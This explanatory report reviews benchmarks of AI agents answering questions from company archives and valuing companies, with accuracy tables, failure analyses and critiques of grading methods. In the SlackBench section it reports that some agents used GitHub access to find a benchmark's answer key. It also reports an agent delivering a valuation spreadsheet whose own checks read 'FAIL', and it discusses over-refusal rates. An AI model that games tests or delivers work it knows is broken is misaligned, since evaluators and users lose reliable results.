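| Insufficient evidence | 65.5% / 72.4% | 87.4% / 74.7% | 73.6% / 63.2% |
| All questions | 52.6% / 68.0% | 47.6% / 63.9% | 34.9% / 43.1% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which predates GPT-6 Astra, had the highest overall accuracy, but when given only ten records to read, it answered about a third of the conflict questions correctly. Lee and colleagues conclude that models struggle to choose between conflicting records, but part of the difficulty is retrieving all the records needed. Resolving a conflict between sources takes 2.2 records on average, and resolving a conflict over time takes 2.9, compared with 1.3 to 2.0 for the other answerable questions. A model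 limited to ten records is therefore more likely to lack one it needs for a conflict question than for the others.

The results with 50 records support this explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 19 points on conflicts between sources and 24 on conflicts over time, but only 14 where the evidence was sufficient. The gap between conflict questions and the others shrank from about 24 points to 17, so some of the original gap came from missing records. The remaining 17 points could reflect poor judgement, records that were still missing, or both.

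Accuracy also depends on how many records a question needs and whether they are text or images. These are GPT-5.6 Sol's results with ten retrieved records:

| Evidence needed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One text record | 83.3% |
| Several text records | 51.5% |
| One image | 52.9% |
| Several images | 27.5% |
| Text and images together | 25.6% |

A company that tests its assistant on single facts from written documents could expect it to succeed about five times in six, then find that it fails three times in four when the facts come from several slides. The figures measure retrieval and reading together, so part of this gap may arise because the assistant is worse at finding charts than messages.

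One example suggests how models go wrong with conflicting records. In one project, a revised memo corrects the number of interviews from 43 to 34 and adds a new row with the value 23, while the team's notes still show an older figure of 32. Asked for the value in the new row, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 34, the most prominent correction, instead of 23.

In the other example, a team moves a deadline from 8 p.m. on 1 September to 6 p.m. on 2 September. The model correctly gave the current deadline. When asked for the deadline just before the change, it gave the new one again, although both deadlines were in the same conversation. An assistant that made the same error would tell Alder's account manager that the notice period had always been 60 days.

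### Failing to find the evidence or failing to use it

When a model answers a question about an archive incorrectly, it may have failed to find the right document, or it may have had the document and misjudged it. Better search helps only with the first problem. Researchers can tell the two apart by asking the same questions while changing which documents the model receives.

*Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) simulates a software company with 530 employees and an archive of 39,190 items, including messages, meeting transcripts and records of code changes. Its benchmark, HERB, includes questions such as which features a team discussed but never built. Each model answered under four conditions: searching the whole archive, searching only the relevant product's records, reading all of that product's records at once, and reading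 only the evidence needed for the answer. Scores run from 0 to 100.

| Model | Searches whole archive | Searches product's records | Reads all product's records | Reads only needed evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.4 | 41.9 | 76.6 | 85.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.0 | 34.8 | 58.7 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 43.4 | 38.8 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 25.3 | 35.3 | 18.2 | 70.1 |

These models are long out of date, but the test design is still useful. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 60 points when it was given the evidence instead of having to find it, and was still 14 points short of a perfect score, so finding evidence was its larger problem. Llama did worse when it read all the product's records than when it searched them, but scored 70 when it was given only the evidence. For Llama, having the relevant documents in the prompt helped little unless the irrelevant ones were removed.

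The last condition overstates what better search could achieve. The model receives only the right documents, so it can infer that all of them matter. A real search system would also return some irrelevant ones.

For each of two models, Choubey and colleagues also examined 50 answers that scored zero even though the model had the exact evidence. Gemini reasoned incorrectly in 32 cases, ignored part of the evidence in 16 and gave no answer in two. A common mistake was to assume that people who discussed an earlier version of a product had helped to make it. When asked which customer had the most open bugs, both models counted only bugs that someone had reopened and left out those that nobody had ever fixed.

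Few of these mistakes involve choosing between contradictory records. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) tests that more directly with a larger archive, about 500,000 documents generated for a fictional technology company. Some are copies of other documents with particular facts changed to create conflicts. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in every condition, and only the search method varied: a keyword search, a search by similarity of meaning, or an agent that explored the folders.

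On the 20 conflict questions, the model answered 90% correctly with keyword search, 80% with the agent and 60% with similarity search. These methods found 83%, 73% and 55% of the needed documents, respectively. Since the answering model was the same, the differences suggest that finding the documents was the main obstacle. However, the gap between the best and worst methods is only six questions. Lee and colleagues point out that this benchmark accepts only the most recent value, which makes its conflicts easier than questions about what applied on an earlier date.

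*EnterpriseRAG*, which is unrelated to EnterpriseRAG-Bench, removes the search step. It took 491 real questions from the logs of working systems and gave contradictory passages directly to 13 models. In 309 such cases, the share of contradictions that models pointed out ranged from 18.5% for GPT-4.1 to 44.3% for DeepSeek-R1, with Claude Opus 4.5 at 26.9%. Better search could not have helped, because the models already had both versions.

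This scoring tests whether a model notices a conflict, not whether it resolves the conflict correctly. Noticing still matters because a reader who doesn't know that the documents conflict cannot catch a wrong choice.

All 13 models pointed out more contradictions when their instructions covered how to treat conflicts. The researchers did not assign these instructions at random, so the cases that had them may have been easier. Such an instruction is still easy to add. It helped much less when the passages lacked the answer, perhaps because missing information, unlike a contradiction, isn't visible on the page.

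More recent results suggest that strong models can apply most of a company's written rules once they find them. In SynthCorp, Claude Opus 5.5 answered 55% of 256 database questions correctly when it saw only the structure of the tables. Adding the best-matching document raised this to 71%, and tools for repeated searching raised it to 87%. When it could instead open the files directly, it reached 89%, or 94% when differences in format were not counted as errors. Across the three models tested, the other errors included missing a second relevant document and using an outdated or partial table instead of the official one.

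Finding data is a smaller part of the problem when the agent starts with a description of what is available. For *Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?* (2026), Ma, Shankar and colleagues interviewed six companies about their data, then rearranged 17 public datasets to reproduce the faults in it. In the resulting Data Agent Benchmark, the facts needed for one answer are spread across several databases, often with names that do not match or values embedded in text. The best agent, which ran on GPT-5.5, answered 57% of the 104 questions correctly on a single attempt.

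Only 11% of the wrong answers came from looking in the wrong place. Another 31% came from a plan that could not have worked, such as averaging each book's average rating when the question required an average of all reviews. Another 57% came from carrying out a sound plan badly. In one case, a program that searched for "MALE" also counted every "FEMALE". A model judge assigned these causes, and a human reviewer fully agreed with it on only 20 of 30 cases. A second judge gave different percentages, but its share for looking in the wrong place was similarly low, at 13%.

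HERB and the Data Agent Benchmark therefore reach opposite conclusions about where agents fail, and both can be right because their tasks differ. Agents in HERB search 39,000 loosely organised messages and documents, so they can easily miss something. Agents in the Data Agent Benchmark already have a list of the databases and their columns, so they have less to find and more to calculate. A company needs to know which benchmark its own tasks resemble before it spends money on better search.

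*MMEnterprise-Bench* falls between the two, and its results do not fully show how much of the difficulty comes from retrieval. Its retrieval program found 41% of the needed evidence with ten records, 57% with 50 and 65% with 100. Across those three settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 52.6% to 68.0% to 75.9%. The small Qwen3.5-2B scored 23.6%, 25.0% and 22.2%, so it could not use the extra evidence.

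Even with 100 records, about a third of the listed evidence was missing, so the remaining errors cannot all count as failures of judgement. Researchers could test this by giving the model a whole project to read, as HERB does. Projects average about 89,000 tokens, and even the largest would fit within the context limit of the models in HERB. A model that read the whole project and still gave the wrong deadline would have failed to weigh the evidence.

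### Recognising that the archive has no answer

In *MMEnterprise-Bench*, reading more of the archive made only four of the ten models better at recognising when the answer was not there. When the number of records rose from 10 to 50, GPT-5.6 Sol improved from 65.5% to 72.4% on unanswerable questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 74.7% to 80.5%. The other six models got worse, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, which fell from 87.4% to 74.7%.

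These changes are small in absolute terms. Out of 87 questions, Gemini 3.8 Flash fell by 11 and GPT-5.6 Sol gained six. But extra records could plausibly cause movement in both directions. They can show a careful model that the archive covers the subject but lacks the particular fact, and they can also contain a related figure that a less careful model mistakes for the answer.

A high score on unanswerable questions may also come from having too little information. Choubey and colleagues gave GPT-4o HERB's questions with no documents at all. It handled 89% of the unanswerable ones correctly, better than any system with access to the archive, because it had little basis for answering anything. On the answerable questions it scored 4.6 out of 100. Too little information may also partly explain Gemini 3.8 Flash's 87.4% with ten records. Scoring each unanswerable question together with its answerable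 original, as the paired tests in the previous section do, would help distinguish recognizing unanswerable questions from general caution, but *MMEnterprise-Bench* does not do this.

The difficulty of unanswerable questions also depends on how researchers write them. GPT-5.4 recognised all 20 unanswerable questions in *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* with every search method. The questions that Lee and colleagues made by changing one detail are probably harder, because the archive still contains the records that answered the original. For example, an assistant may correctly report that it found nothing about a supplier called Birch, but still invent a notice period for a third Alder contract.

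Gruenbaum and colleagues report errors in a way that is more useful to a company, with separate counts for wrong answers, *false abstentions* (their term for over-refusals) and runs without a usable answer. Nine models each attempted 33 questions three times. GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 69.7% of its runs and GPT-5.5 in 66.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. But GPT-5.6 Sol had 17 wrong answers and 13 false abstentions, whereas GPT-5.5 had no wrong answers, 17 false abstentions and 16 runs without a usable answer.

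If we apply the penalties used earlier for the Alder question (100 for a mistake and 10 for a referral) and assume a colleague takes over every unanswered question, GPT-5.6 Sol's failures total 1,830 and GPT-5.5's total 330. The two models are almost equal on accuracy. The test covers only one invented company, so the counts are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a reason to prefer GPT-5.5.

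### A comparison with people

Most of these benchmarks do not show how well a competent employee would do, but *SlackBench* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2026) includes a human comparison. Its archive is also less artificial than the others. It contains about 3,000 Slack messages, linked to real code and documents, in which people and AI agents discussed research projects they carried out together. People wrote 35% of the messages and substantially rewrote another 35%.

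Three researchers who had not helped build the benchmark attempted the same 140 tasks as the agents. They could use AI tools, so the comparison is between AI agents and people with AI assistance. The table gives accuracy for the people and for three of the 33 systems tested.

| Task | People | Gemini 4 Argon | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find specific information | 91% | 70.7% | 67.8% | 62.1% |
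| Decline and explain why | 90% | 90.3% | 71.5% | 54.2% |
| Summarise for a purpose | 82% | 76.7% | 72.0% | 65.7% |
| Infer a situation from behaviour | 75% | 83.3% | 83.3% | 60.0% |
| Average of the four | 84.5% | 80.3% | 73.7% | 60.5% |

The margin of error for the human average runs from 77% to 92%, so Gemini 4 Argon may be as good as the people tested overall. It matched them at declining questions and did better at inferring situations, such as which team member was avoiding work. It was clearly weakest at finding specific information. Meta's Muse Wonder scored 81% on tasks of that kind, still ten points below the people.

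One cause of failure was checking too narrowly. When asked for the last meeting between two colleagues, an agent might find a date in one channel, read only the nearby messages to confirm it, and miss a later meeting in another channel. The agent has found the first document and read it correctly, but later evidence overturns its answer. For Alder, the agent would need to look for amendments even after finding a clear notice period in the master agreement.

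Agents also mistook plans for results. An agent might be asked about a section that someone had only proposed for a paper, look at related files, and invent the section's contents. Company archives contain many draft policies and abandoned proposals, so an assistant that treats these as decisions could confidently misstate what the company has agreed to.

Models also sometimes answered questions that contained a false assumption as if the assumption were true. When asked whether a workaround had fixed an issue with the service OpenRouter, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol began by answering that it had. It mentioned only at the end that its answer concerned a different service, and it never confirmed that no such OpenRouter issue existed. An employee who read only the first sentence would wrongly believe that the workaround had fixed an OpenRouter issue. GPT-6 Astra gave this kind of answer on 25% of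 the tasks that called for declining, compared with 8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

The software that connects an agent to the archive also made a large difference. Li and colleagues gave seven models the same Slack messages either through search tools or as files they could open directly. Direct access raised accuracy by about eight points on average. GPT-5.5 improved from 45.5% to 59.9%, so its low score with the search tools was partly due to how it had to look things up.

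During development, some agents used their access to GitHub to find the repository that held the benchmark's reference answers. The researchers report that this was rare, but anyone who tests an assistant on an archive should keep the answer key where the assistant cannot reach it.

### What invented archives leave out

Computed answer keys work only if each question has one correct answer, so the researchers removed many of the ambiguities that office workers face. Zhang and colleagues added conditions to questions that had several defensible readings. Gruenbaum and colleagues dropped questions whose answer was a tie. Choubey and colleagues changed "Which customer" to "Find the name of the company" because "customer" could also mean a contact person. Ma and colleagues left out open-ended questions such as why sales are falling.

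These choices make scoring fair, but they also limit what a high score means. The company's invented history determines the reference answer for each conflict in *MMEnterprise-Bench*. A model can learn that a corrected figure replaces the old one without learning what to do when nobody has decided which of two figures is right. Testing that situation requires several professionals to judge the same evidence, as a later section describes.

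The scoring can also miss a failure to choose between conflicting answers. Ma and colleagues check whether a reply contains the correct answer and ignore any incorrect information beside it, so a reply of "60 or 90 days" could pass when only one figure is correct.

Conflicts of authority are largely missing too. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) presents a method for answering from conflicting documents and surveys the conflicts that arise in company archives. According to the paper, its test data covers outdated, false and irrelevant documents, but not conflicts between sources with different levels of authority. The data also omits approval status and the part of the organisation to which a rule applies, because the underlying records lack that information. The Alder case depends on these matters.

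Invented mistakes also tend to get corrected. The instructions for *MMEnterprise-Bench* call for each scripted error to have someone who makes it, someone who notices it and a moment when it is fixed. SynthCorp keeps a question only if the relevant change left evidence visible to an agent. In a real office, a wrong figure may stay in a report for years because nobody notices it, or two people may settle a discrepancy by phone and write nothing down. An agent should then report the uncertainty or ask someone, but a test built from visible corrections gives it little chance to do so.

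The invented histories are also short. When a question in *MMEnterprise-Bench* needs several records, the median time between the earliest and the latest is 24 hours. A real contract dispute, by contrast, may involve documents written years apart by people who have since left the company.

It is less clear whether generated archives make the search itself too easy. Sun and colleagues compared their generated archive with part of the real archive of Onyx, the company behind the benchmark. They scored how similar documents were in meaning, with 1 meaning identical. A document's ten nearest neighbours scored 0.83 in both archives and 0.69 in a collection of web pages, so the generated archive has about as many close distractors as the real one. But documents from different topic groups scored 0.50 in the generated archive and 0.36 in Onyx's, which means that the real archive covered a wider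 range of subjects.

The generated Slack conversations also stay on topic far more than real ones, with few misunderstandings, jokes or unrelated interruptions. Sun and colleagues point out that this could make the tasks easier or harder, since an assistant has less irrelevant text to discard but also encounters less realistic noise.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tried to measure realism directly by scoring each company's data against statistics from real businesses and searching it for signs that it was generated, such as customers named Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3. Over several revisions, the average realism score rose from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100, and the share of suspicious records fell from 55% to zero. They used both measures to guide the revisions, so the improvement partly reflects fitting the data to the test. They also acknowledge that text from templates cannot match the variety and errors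 of human writing, and that a stronger detector might still tell the two apart.

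## Comparisons with professionals who disagree

The designers of invented archives removed questions with more than one defensible answer, but company valuation consists largely of such questions. Two analysts can read the same accounts, make no errors and still value the company very differently. Lu and colleagues, whose comparison of analysts appeared in the first section, built the GAUGE benchmark (July 2026) to test how well agents value companies.

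To value a company, an analyst usually builds a spreadsheet known as a financial model. It sets out the company's past accounts, projects them several years ahead and converts the projected cash into a value per share. Future cash is worth less than cash today, especially if the business is risky, so the analyst reduces it by a yearly discount rate. The usual rate is the *weighted average cost of capital*, or WACC. It is the return that shareholders and lenders require, weighted by how much of the company's funding each group provides:

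WACC = equity share × cost of equity + debt share × cost of debt after tax

In one GAUGE task, an agent valued the engineering company Emerson. It assumed 85.4% equity at a cost of 9.75% and 14.6% debt at 3.6%, which gives a weighted average cost of capital of 8.85%.

Small changes in the discount rate (WACC) have large effects on a company's estimated value. If a company's cash flow grows by 2.5% a year forever, the company is worth 1/(WACC − 0.025) times next year's cash flow. That is 15.7 times at a WACC of 8.85%, and 12.8 times, or 19% less, at 10.32%. Those rates differ by 1.47 percentage points, the median difference Lu and colleagues found between two analysts' rates for the same company.

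### Analysts graded against other analysts

Many finance benchmarks compare an agent's figures with those of one expert. Lu and colleagues tested this practice on professionals. They took 137 workbooks in which two or three analysts had independently valued each of 65 companies, and used each workbook as the answer key for the others on the same company.

The score was the share of figures that fell within a set tolerance of the key, such as 5% for revenue, half a percentage point for WACC and 10% for the share price. In 108 comparisons, both workbooks contained at least three of the nine figures. The median score was 0.33, and 93% of the comparisons scored below 0.70. With tolerances four times as wide, the median rose to 0.80, but a third of the comparisons still scored below 0.70.

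Agreement varied greatly between quantities:

| Quantity | Meaning | Agreement at the standard tolerance | At three times the tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-free rate | Return on a very safe investment, usually a government bond | 66% | 90% |
| Next year's revenue | Forecast sales | 47% | 60% |
| Equity risk premium | Extra return that investors require from shares in general | 42% | 81% |
| Tax rate | Share of profit that goes in tax | 32% | 66% |
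| Beta | How strongly the company's shares move with the market | 27% | 67% |
| Terminal growth | Yearly growth after the detailed forecast ends | 27% | 47% |
| Share price | The value per share that the analyst arrives at | 24% | 53% |
| WACC | The discount rate | 13% | 56% |

Lu and colleagues call this pattern an *observability gradient*, meaning that analysts agree most on figures they can look up and least on figures that require judgement about the particular company. The top of the table fits this well, since anyone can check a government bond's return. The rest fits less well, because analysts agreed more often on next year's revenue, which nobody can observe yet, than on the tax rate.

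WACC ranks last at the standard tolerance, but at three times that width it ranks above both terminal growth and the share price. It is calculated from several of the other figures, so disagreements about those figures also affect it.

Some of the disagreement may come from poor work or from valuations made for different purposes, but different dates are a less likely explanation. When the researchers compared only workbooks based on the same year's accounts, the median score was still 0.33, and share prices differed by more than 10% in all 14 comparisons. The audit shows that matching one analyst is a poor test of competence, but it doesn't show that every analyst's figure was defensible.

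A single expert's answer key can also contain plain mistakes. The former hedge fund analyst theagenticanalyst reports in *finance ai benchmarks are misleading* that 12% of the public questions in another benchmark, BigFinanceBench, have problems, including reference answers that contradict their own inputs.

### Grading against a range of practice

GAUGE grades differently depending on whether a question has only one answer. Its 196 tasks come from a collection of 1,001 professional workbooks. For each task, an agent receives three years of a company's accounts and must produce a working spreadsheet, a short investment memo and a list of its assumptions with their sources.

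The grading uses 56 criteria. Code checks 29 of them, such as whether past revenue matches the accounts and whether forecasts are live formulas. A model judge scores another 23, such as whether the memo makes claims that events could prove wrong. Its judgments matched the expert consensus in 87% of sampled cases. Numerical rules cover the remaining four. Each criterion scores 0 points for a fail, 60 for a pass and 100 for an excellent result, but code checks can only pass or fail.

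The scoring rule for the weighted average cost of capital (WACC) combines two ranges. The first runs from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the rates that analysts used for companies in the same industry. The second extends 3.74 percentage points either side of the rate that one analyst chose for this company. That distance is the 90th percentile of the differences between the rates of analysts who valued the same company. An agent's rate earns 100 points if it lies in both ranges, and 60 if it lies outside their overlap but within half the overlap's width of either end.

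Suppose the industry range is 7.5% to 11% and the analyst used 9.5% (both invented figures). The analyst's range, 5.76% to 13.24%, contains the whole industry range, so the overlap is the industry range itself. It is 3.5 percentage points wide, and the outer zones extend it down to 5.75% and up to 12.75%. The agent's 8.85% would earn 100 points, 12% would earn 60 and 13% would earn none.

The analyst's own rate makes no difference in this example, and would matter only if it were unusual for the industry. If the analyst had used 13%, the overlap would run from 9.26% to 11%, and the agent's 8.85% would get 60 points. The analyst's 13% would get none, because the outer zone ends at 11.87%. An expert who had good reasons to treat a company as an exception can therefore fail under this rule.

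GAUGE also relies partly on a single answer key. One of its four numerical rules compares the agent's forecast profit margin with a single analyst's hidden figure, the practice that the audit criticises.

The ranges also have little influence on the final ranking of agents. When the researchers removed all four numerical rules, the new ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with the original, where 1 means an identical order. Removing the model judge's criteria reduced the correlation to 0.68. GAUGE is a good demonstration of how to grade against a range, but the differences between its agents' scores come mostly from a judge applying written criteria.

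Averaging many criteria can hide an error that makes the spreadsheet useless, so each of eight structural errors caps the total score. A spreadsheet can score at most 40 if the company's assets don't equal its liabilities plus its owners' equity. The lowest cap, 35, applies when a forecast uses information from after the valuation date.

DeepSeek's V4 Flash met 24 of 25 scored criteria in a valuation of Verizon, but the two sides of its balance sheet differed by more than 20% of total assets in every forecast year. The spreadsheet's checks displayed "FAIL" five times, and the agent delivered it anyway. A scoring cap reduced the agent's score from 69.6 to 40.

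### How people and agents scored

Lu and colleagues also gave three tasks each to 55 people. This table compares them with the best of 24 agents:

| Group | Overall score | Construction criteria passed | Judgement criteria passed | Completed attempts with a structural error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 senior analysts | 88.3 | 92.5% | 88.9% | 17% |
| 18 junior analysts | 66.0 | 85.8% | 59.1% | 55% |
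| 25 finance students | 43.2 | 65.7% | 45.2% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53.4 | 93% | 78% | 10% |

The benchmark clearly separates levels of experience. The lowest-scoring senior analyst got 83.8, above the highest-scoring junior's 76.6. Claude Fable 5 scored above the average student but below every senior analyst and 15 of the 18 juniors.

The gap between the agent and the professionals is harder to interpret, because the reported human scores do not fit the published scoring rules. Code checks earn at most 60 points and appear in all five parts of the assessment. If every criterion is used, a perfect spreadsheet would score about 79, but every senior analyst scored higher. Claude Fable 5 also passed more criteria of both kinds than the junior analysts and made fewer structural errors, but scored lower overall. Either the description of the scoring is incomplete or the human scores are on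 a different scale. The order of the three human groups is more trustworthy than the 35-point gap between the best agent and the senior analysts.

People also had more time, taking a median of 200 to 273 minutes per attempt, while agents were limited to 30 minutes. The limit hurt some agents badly. Doubao 2.1-pro, for example, completed only a quarter of its tasks. The limit probably affected Claude Fable 5 less, since it completed every task and usually finished early, but it might have checked its work more thoroughly if told it had four hours.

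The researchers switched off extended reasoning for most agents because long replies exceeded a limit of the service they used. Claude Fable 5 did not accept that setting, so its reasoning stayed on. This may explain part of its lead over Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 49.6.

Comparing an agent's skills with each other avoids some of these problems. All 24 agents passed a larger share of the construction criteria than of the judgement criteria, with a median gap of 26 points. The gap was 27 points for junior analysts and under 4 for senior ones, so the agents resemble juniors in this respect. However, the "judgement" criteria cover more than judgement, including code checks such as whether the agent copied past revenue correctly.

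Agents defined free cash flow correctly in 98% of cases, but separated spending that maintains existing equipment from spending that expands the business in only 2%, and tested how the valuation depended on the company's operations in 9%. In the Emerson valuation, the agent showed how the share price would change with the weighted average cost of capital (WACC) and terminal growth, which an analyst can do for almost any company. It did not test the effect of sales volumes or prices, which determine how well a manufacturer does.

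The agents' discount rates (WACC) suggest the same weakness. In 532 completed runs, 40% of the rates were multiples of half a percentage point, compared with 12% in 120 professional workbooks. A round rate isn't necessarily wrong, and the agents' rankings of companies by WACC matched an analyst's about as closely as two analysts' rankings matched each other. The agents seem to distinguish riskier companies from safer ones, but to choose a typical rate more often than they derive one from the company's circumstances.

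Training on examples did not remove the weakness. The researchers fine-tuned an agent on 146 successful attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 and compared it with the original on 15 tasks. Its valuation score rose by 8.4 points, its assumptions score fell by 4.9, and its overall score hardly changed. In a separate experiment, giving an agent tables of typical industry figures raised its valuation judgement score by 4 points. Both gains came mainly from the criteria that GAUGE grades against professional figures. An agent can therefore learn which figures professionals accept without getting better at the rest of the analysis.

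### Objections to using common practice as the standard

Common practice can be wrong. If most analysts in an industry underestimate a risk, scoring against a range built from their work will reward an agent that repeats the mistake and penalise one that notices it. Lu and colleagues accept that a figure inside the range is one that professionals use, but not necessarily a correct one. Their workbooks and human participants also came through a single commercial provider, and the companies are mostly listed in the US.

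A range wide enough to include most professionals' answers will also include weak ones. To measure this, the researchers removed a company's workbooks, calculated the industry range from the rest, and checked whether the removed figures fell inside it. For WACC, 82% did. When they shifted the same figures by 2.94 percentage points, twice the typical disagreement between analysts, 42% still fell inside. In the earlier example, raising WACC by that much would cut the company's value by about a third.

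Narrower ranges are not clearly better. Across six assumptions, the published ranges excluded 19% of the real figures and 66% of those shifted by twice the typical disagreement. The narrowest ranges tested excluded more of the shifted figures (90%), but also more of the real ones (44%).

A figure can also fall within the range without sound reasoning behind it. An agent that always used the middle of the industry range would get full marks for WACC in most cases without reading the accounts. This strategy is less effective overall because GAUGE's other criteria require sources and explanations, but the score for the figure itself does not measure the reasoning.

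Checking each figure separately can also miss assumptions that are reasonable alone but not together. With a WACC of 7.5% and terminal growth of 4%, the company in the earlier example would be worth 28.6 times next year's cash flow instead of 15.7. GAUGE partly guards against this by comparing the final value with the company's earnings, but it could do so in only 364 of the 1,011 completed runs.

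Ranges also work only for questions whose answers lie on a continuous scale. In the Alder dispute, a range from 30 to 60 days would give full marks to an answer of 45, which is indefensible. Questions like this need a list of acceptable answers and the reasons for each.

### Experts who apply different standards

Another way to handle disagreement is to average the experts' scores. In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the average represents any individual expert's view. They collected 3,109 expert scores for 307 product ideas that AI systems had generated from patents. The experts had at least five years' experience in their field and scored each idea on up to six qualities, using the same written scale.

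The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was often close to zero. For ideas based on language technology patents, it was −0.03 on whether the patented technology could support the product and 0.33 on how innovative the idea was. For materials chemistry, the figures were −0.28 and 0.46.

This does not fit the idea that experts simply agree more about qualities that are easier to observe, since technical feasibility sounds more factual than originality. But alpha may understate how much the experts agreed about feasibility, because they skipped the later questions for very unclear ideas, and alpha tends to be low when most of the remaining scores are similar.

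Experts agreed more about which ideas were above average than about exact scores. Hirota and colleagues conclude that the experts have consistent standards but use the scale differently. Their evidence is weaker than it first appears. They measured agreement on the above-average ideas by dividing the number that both experts chose by the number that at least one chose, and two experts who each picked half the ideas at random would still score about 0.33.

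Predicting individual experts' scores provides better evidence. The researchers gave a language model up to nine earlier scores, either from the expert it had to imitate or from other experts. Scores from the same expert usually led to better predictions. For market size, the share of an expert's top half that the model also placed in its top half rose from 49% to 67%, but for innovativeness it fell from 68% to 56%.

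One idea was to use a patented method of customising software for electronic medical records. The expert gave it 2 out of 5 for innovativeness because the use was already known in healthcare. The model shown this expert's earlier scores also rated it 2, while the model shown other experts' scores rated it 4. The two models described the idea in similar terms but applied different standards for how new something must be to count as innovative.

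A company that averages its experts' scores can end up with a standard that none of them holds. If a cautious engineer gives an idea a 1 and an optimistic salesperson gives it a 5, the average of 3 looks like mild approval from both. If the company kept the scores separate, a manager would see that someone has to decide which standard to apply.

### Recognising the problem without a hint

GAUGE specifies that an agent must value a company, and the business-idea study specifies which quality a model should score. Office requests often give no such guidance. Suppose an employee asks for a friendly email thanking Alder for "confirming the 30 days". The email could become evidence that the employee's company accepted a change to the contract, even though the request looks like a simple writing task.

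*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) tests whether models notice when a routine request hides a different problem. Its 223 tasks come from areas such as negotiation, management and clinical pharmacy. The files contain the relevant facts but don't flag them as important.

In one task, a manager wants a performance improvement plan for a difficult senior engineer. The files show that the engineer once sued a former employer and is the only person who understands three critical systems. According to Maloo, the plan should therefore serve as a legal record and require the engineer to document those systems. It should also set only goals that the engineer can meet alone, because the engineer could blame colleagues if a shared goal were missed. All the leading models wrote conventional plans with collaborative goals and scored zero.

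Each task has five essential criteria, five for depth and five for excellence. An answer that fails any essential criterion scores zero. Otherwise its score is

0.40 + 0.35 × (share of depth criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of excellence criteria met).

The best of 16 models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, met all the essential criteria in 27.9% of tasks. GPT-5.4 came second with 21.1%. Together they passed 82 different tasks, but both passed only 26 of them, so the stronger model failed some tasks that the weaker one passed. There were 107 tasks that no model passed.

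Claude Opus 4.6 met about 60% of the depth criteria even in answers that scored zero. A manager who judged these answers by their detail and presentation could easily miss that they addressed the wrong problem. The performance-pay memo in *DLawBench* failed in a similar way.

An answer can recognise the main problem and still fail because it leaves out one recommendation, so the 27.9% does not mean that the model misunderstood 72% of the situations. If the model met each essential criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five in 28% of tasks. Maloo also reported each model's best run out of three, which makes the results slightly too favourable.

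Maloo argues that models know the relevant concepts but fail to apply them without a prompt. The benchmark does not test this, because Maloo did not run the same tasks with a hint about the hidden problem. If a hint greatly improved the scores, the main difficulty would be recognizing the problem; otherwise, the models would also be unable to solve it. Maloo also did not compare the models with people, so it is unclear how many experienced managers would meet all five essential criteria.

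Some of the answer keys are debatable as well. In a salary negotiation, a candidate with an offer of $180,000 claims to have another for $210,000. To pass, a model must treat the claim as a possible bluff and show that it is willing to let the candidate go. That is sensible if the candidate is easy to replace, but an employer who urgently needs them might reasonably take fewer risks.

In another task, a company with 50 employees and six months of money left must choose between layoffs and a 40% pay cut for everyone. Both save the same amount, and 42 employees have signed a petition for the pay cut. A model passes only if it chooses layoffs, on the grounds that the best people would leave after a pay cut. A chief executive could defend the opposite choice if layoffs would remove people the company cannot do without. Practitioners checked that Maloo's scenarios were realistic and the reasoning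 plausible, but *KWBench* does not report how often they would independently make the same choice.

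## Asking the same question again

An evaluator can test a model on a question with no agreed answer, such as the legal force of the chat message, by asking the question more than once. The repeat can be identical or change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the order of the documents. If the model tells one employee "60 days" on Monday and another "30 days" on Tuesday, anyone can see the problem without knowing the law.

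Repeating a question can also show the highest accuracy a model could have achieved. Suppose a model answers "60 days" in 14 of 20 runs and "30 days" in the other six. If only one answer can be right, the model was wrong at least six times, so its accuracy was at most 70%. This limit doesn't apply if both answers are defensible. Repetition can't establish a minimum accuracy, because a model can make the same mistake in all 20 runs.

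### Legal questions that divided the judges

*LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models from 2024 on 500 US federal appeals in which one judge had dissented. OpenAI's o1 condensed each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and changed the names so that models would not recognise the case. Each model had to choose the winner of each case 20 times, with the *temperature*, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, set to zero.

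| Model | Questions on which the model changed its answer | Agreement with the court |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 10.6% | 52.9% |
| GPT-4o | 43.0% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 50.4% | 46.4% |

The middle column includes questions on which only one run in 20 differed. GPT-4o and Gemini gave nearly unanimous answers to many questions, so two people who each asked once would get conflicting answers less often than these figures suggest. The researchers also tested o1 on 50 of the questions, at its fixed temperature of 1, and its answer changed on 14.

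Setting the temperature to zero does not guarantee identical answers. Small rounding differences, which can depend on the hardware and how busy the server is, may change which word the model picks early in its analysis. But the companies that run these models do not publish enough about their systems for outsiders to confirm this explanation.

A legal expert read pairs of opposite answers, each pair from a single model, and found no unsound analysis in any. The answers differed only in the weight they gave each argument. In a case about commercial speech, for example, the result depended on whether a restriction went further than necessary, and each of the three models answered yes in some runs and no in others.

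There is only weak evidence that models change their answers mainly on the questions that most need a lawyer. All three models changed their answers on only 24 questions, about twice as many as chance alone would produce, so most of the instability was specific to one model. Claude gave the same answer 20 times on each of 447 questions, although judges had disagreed about all of them.

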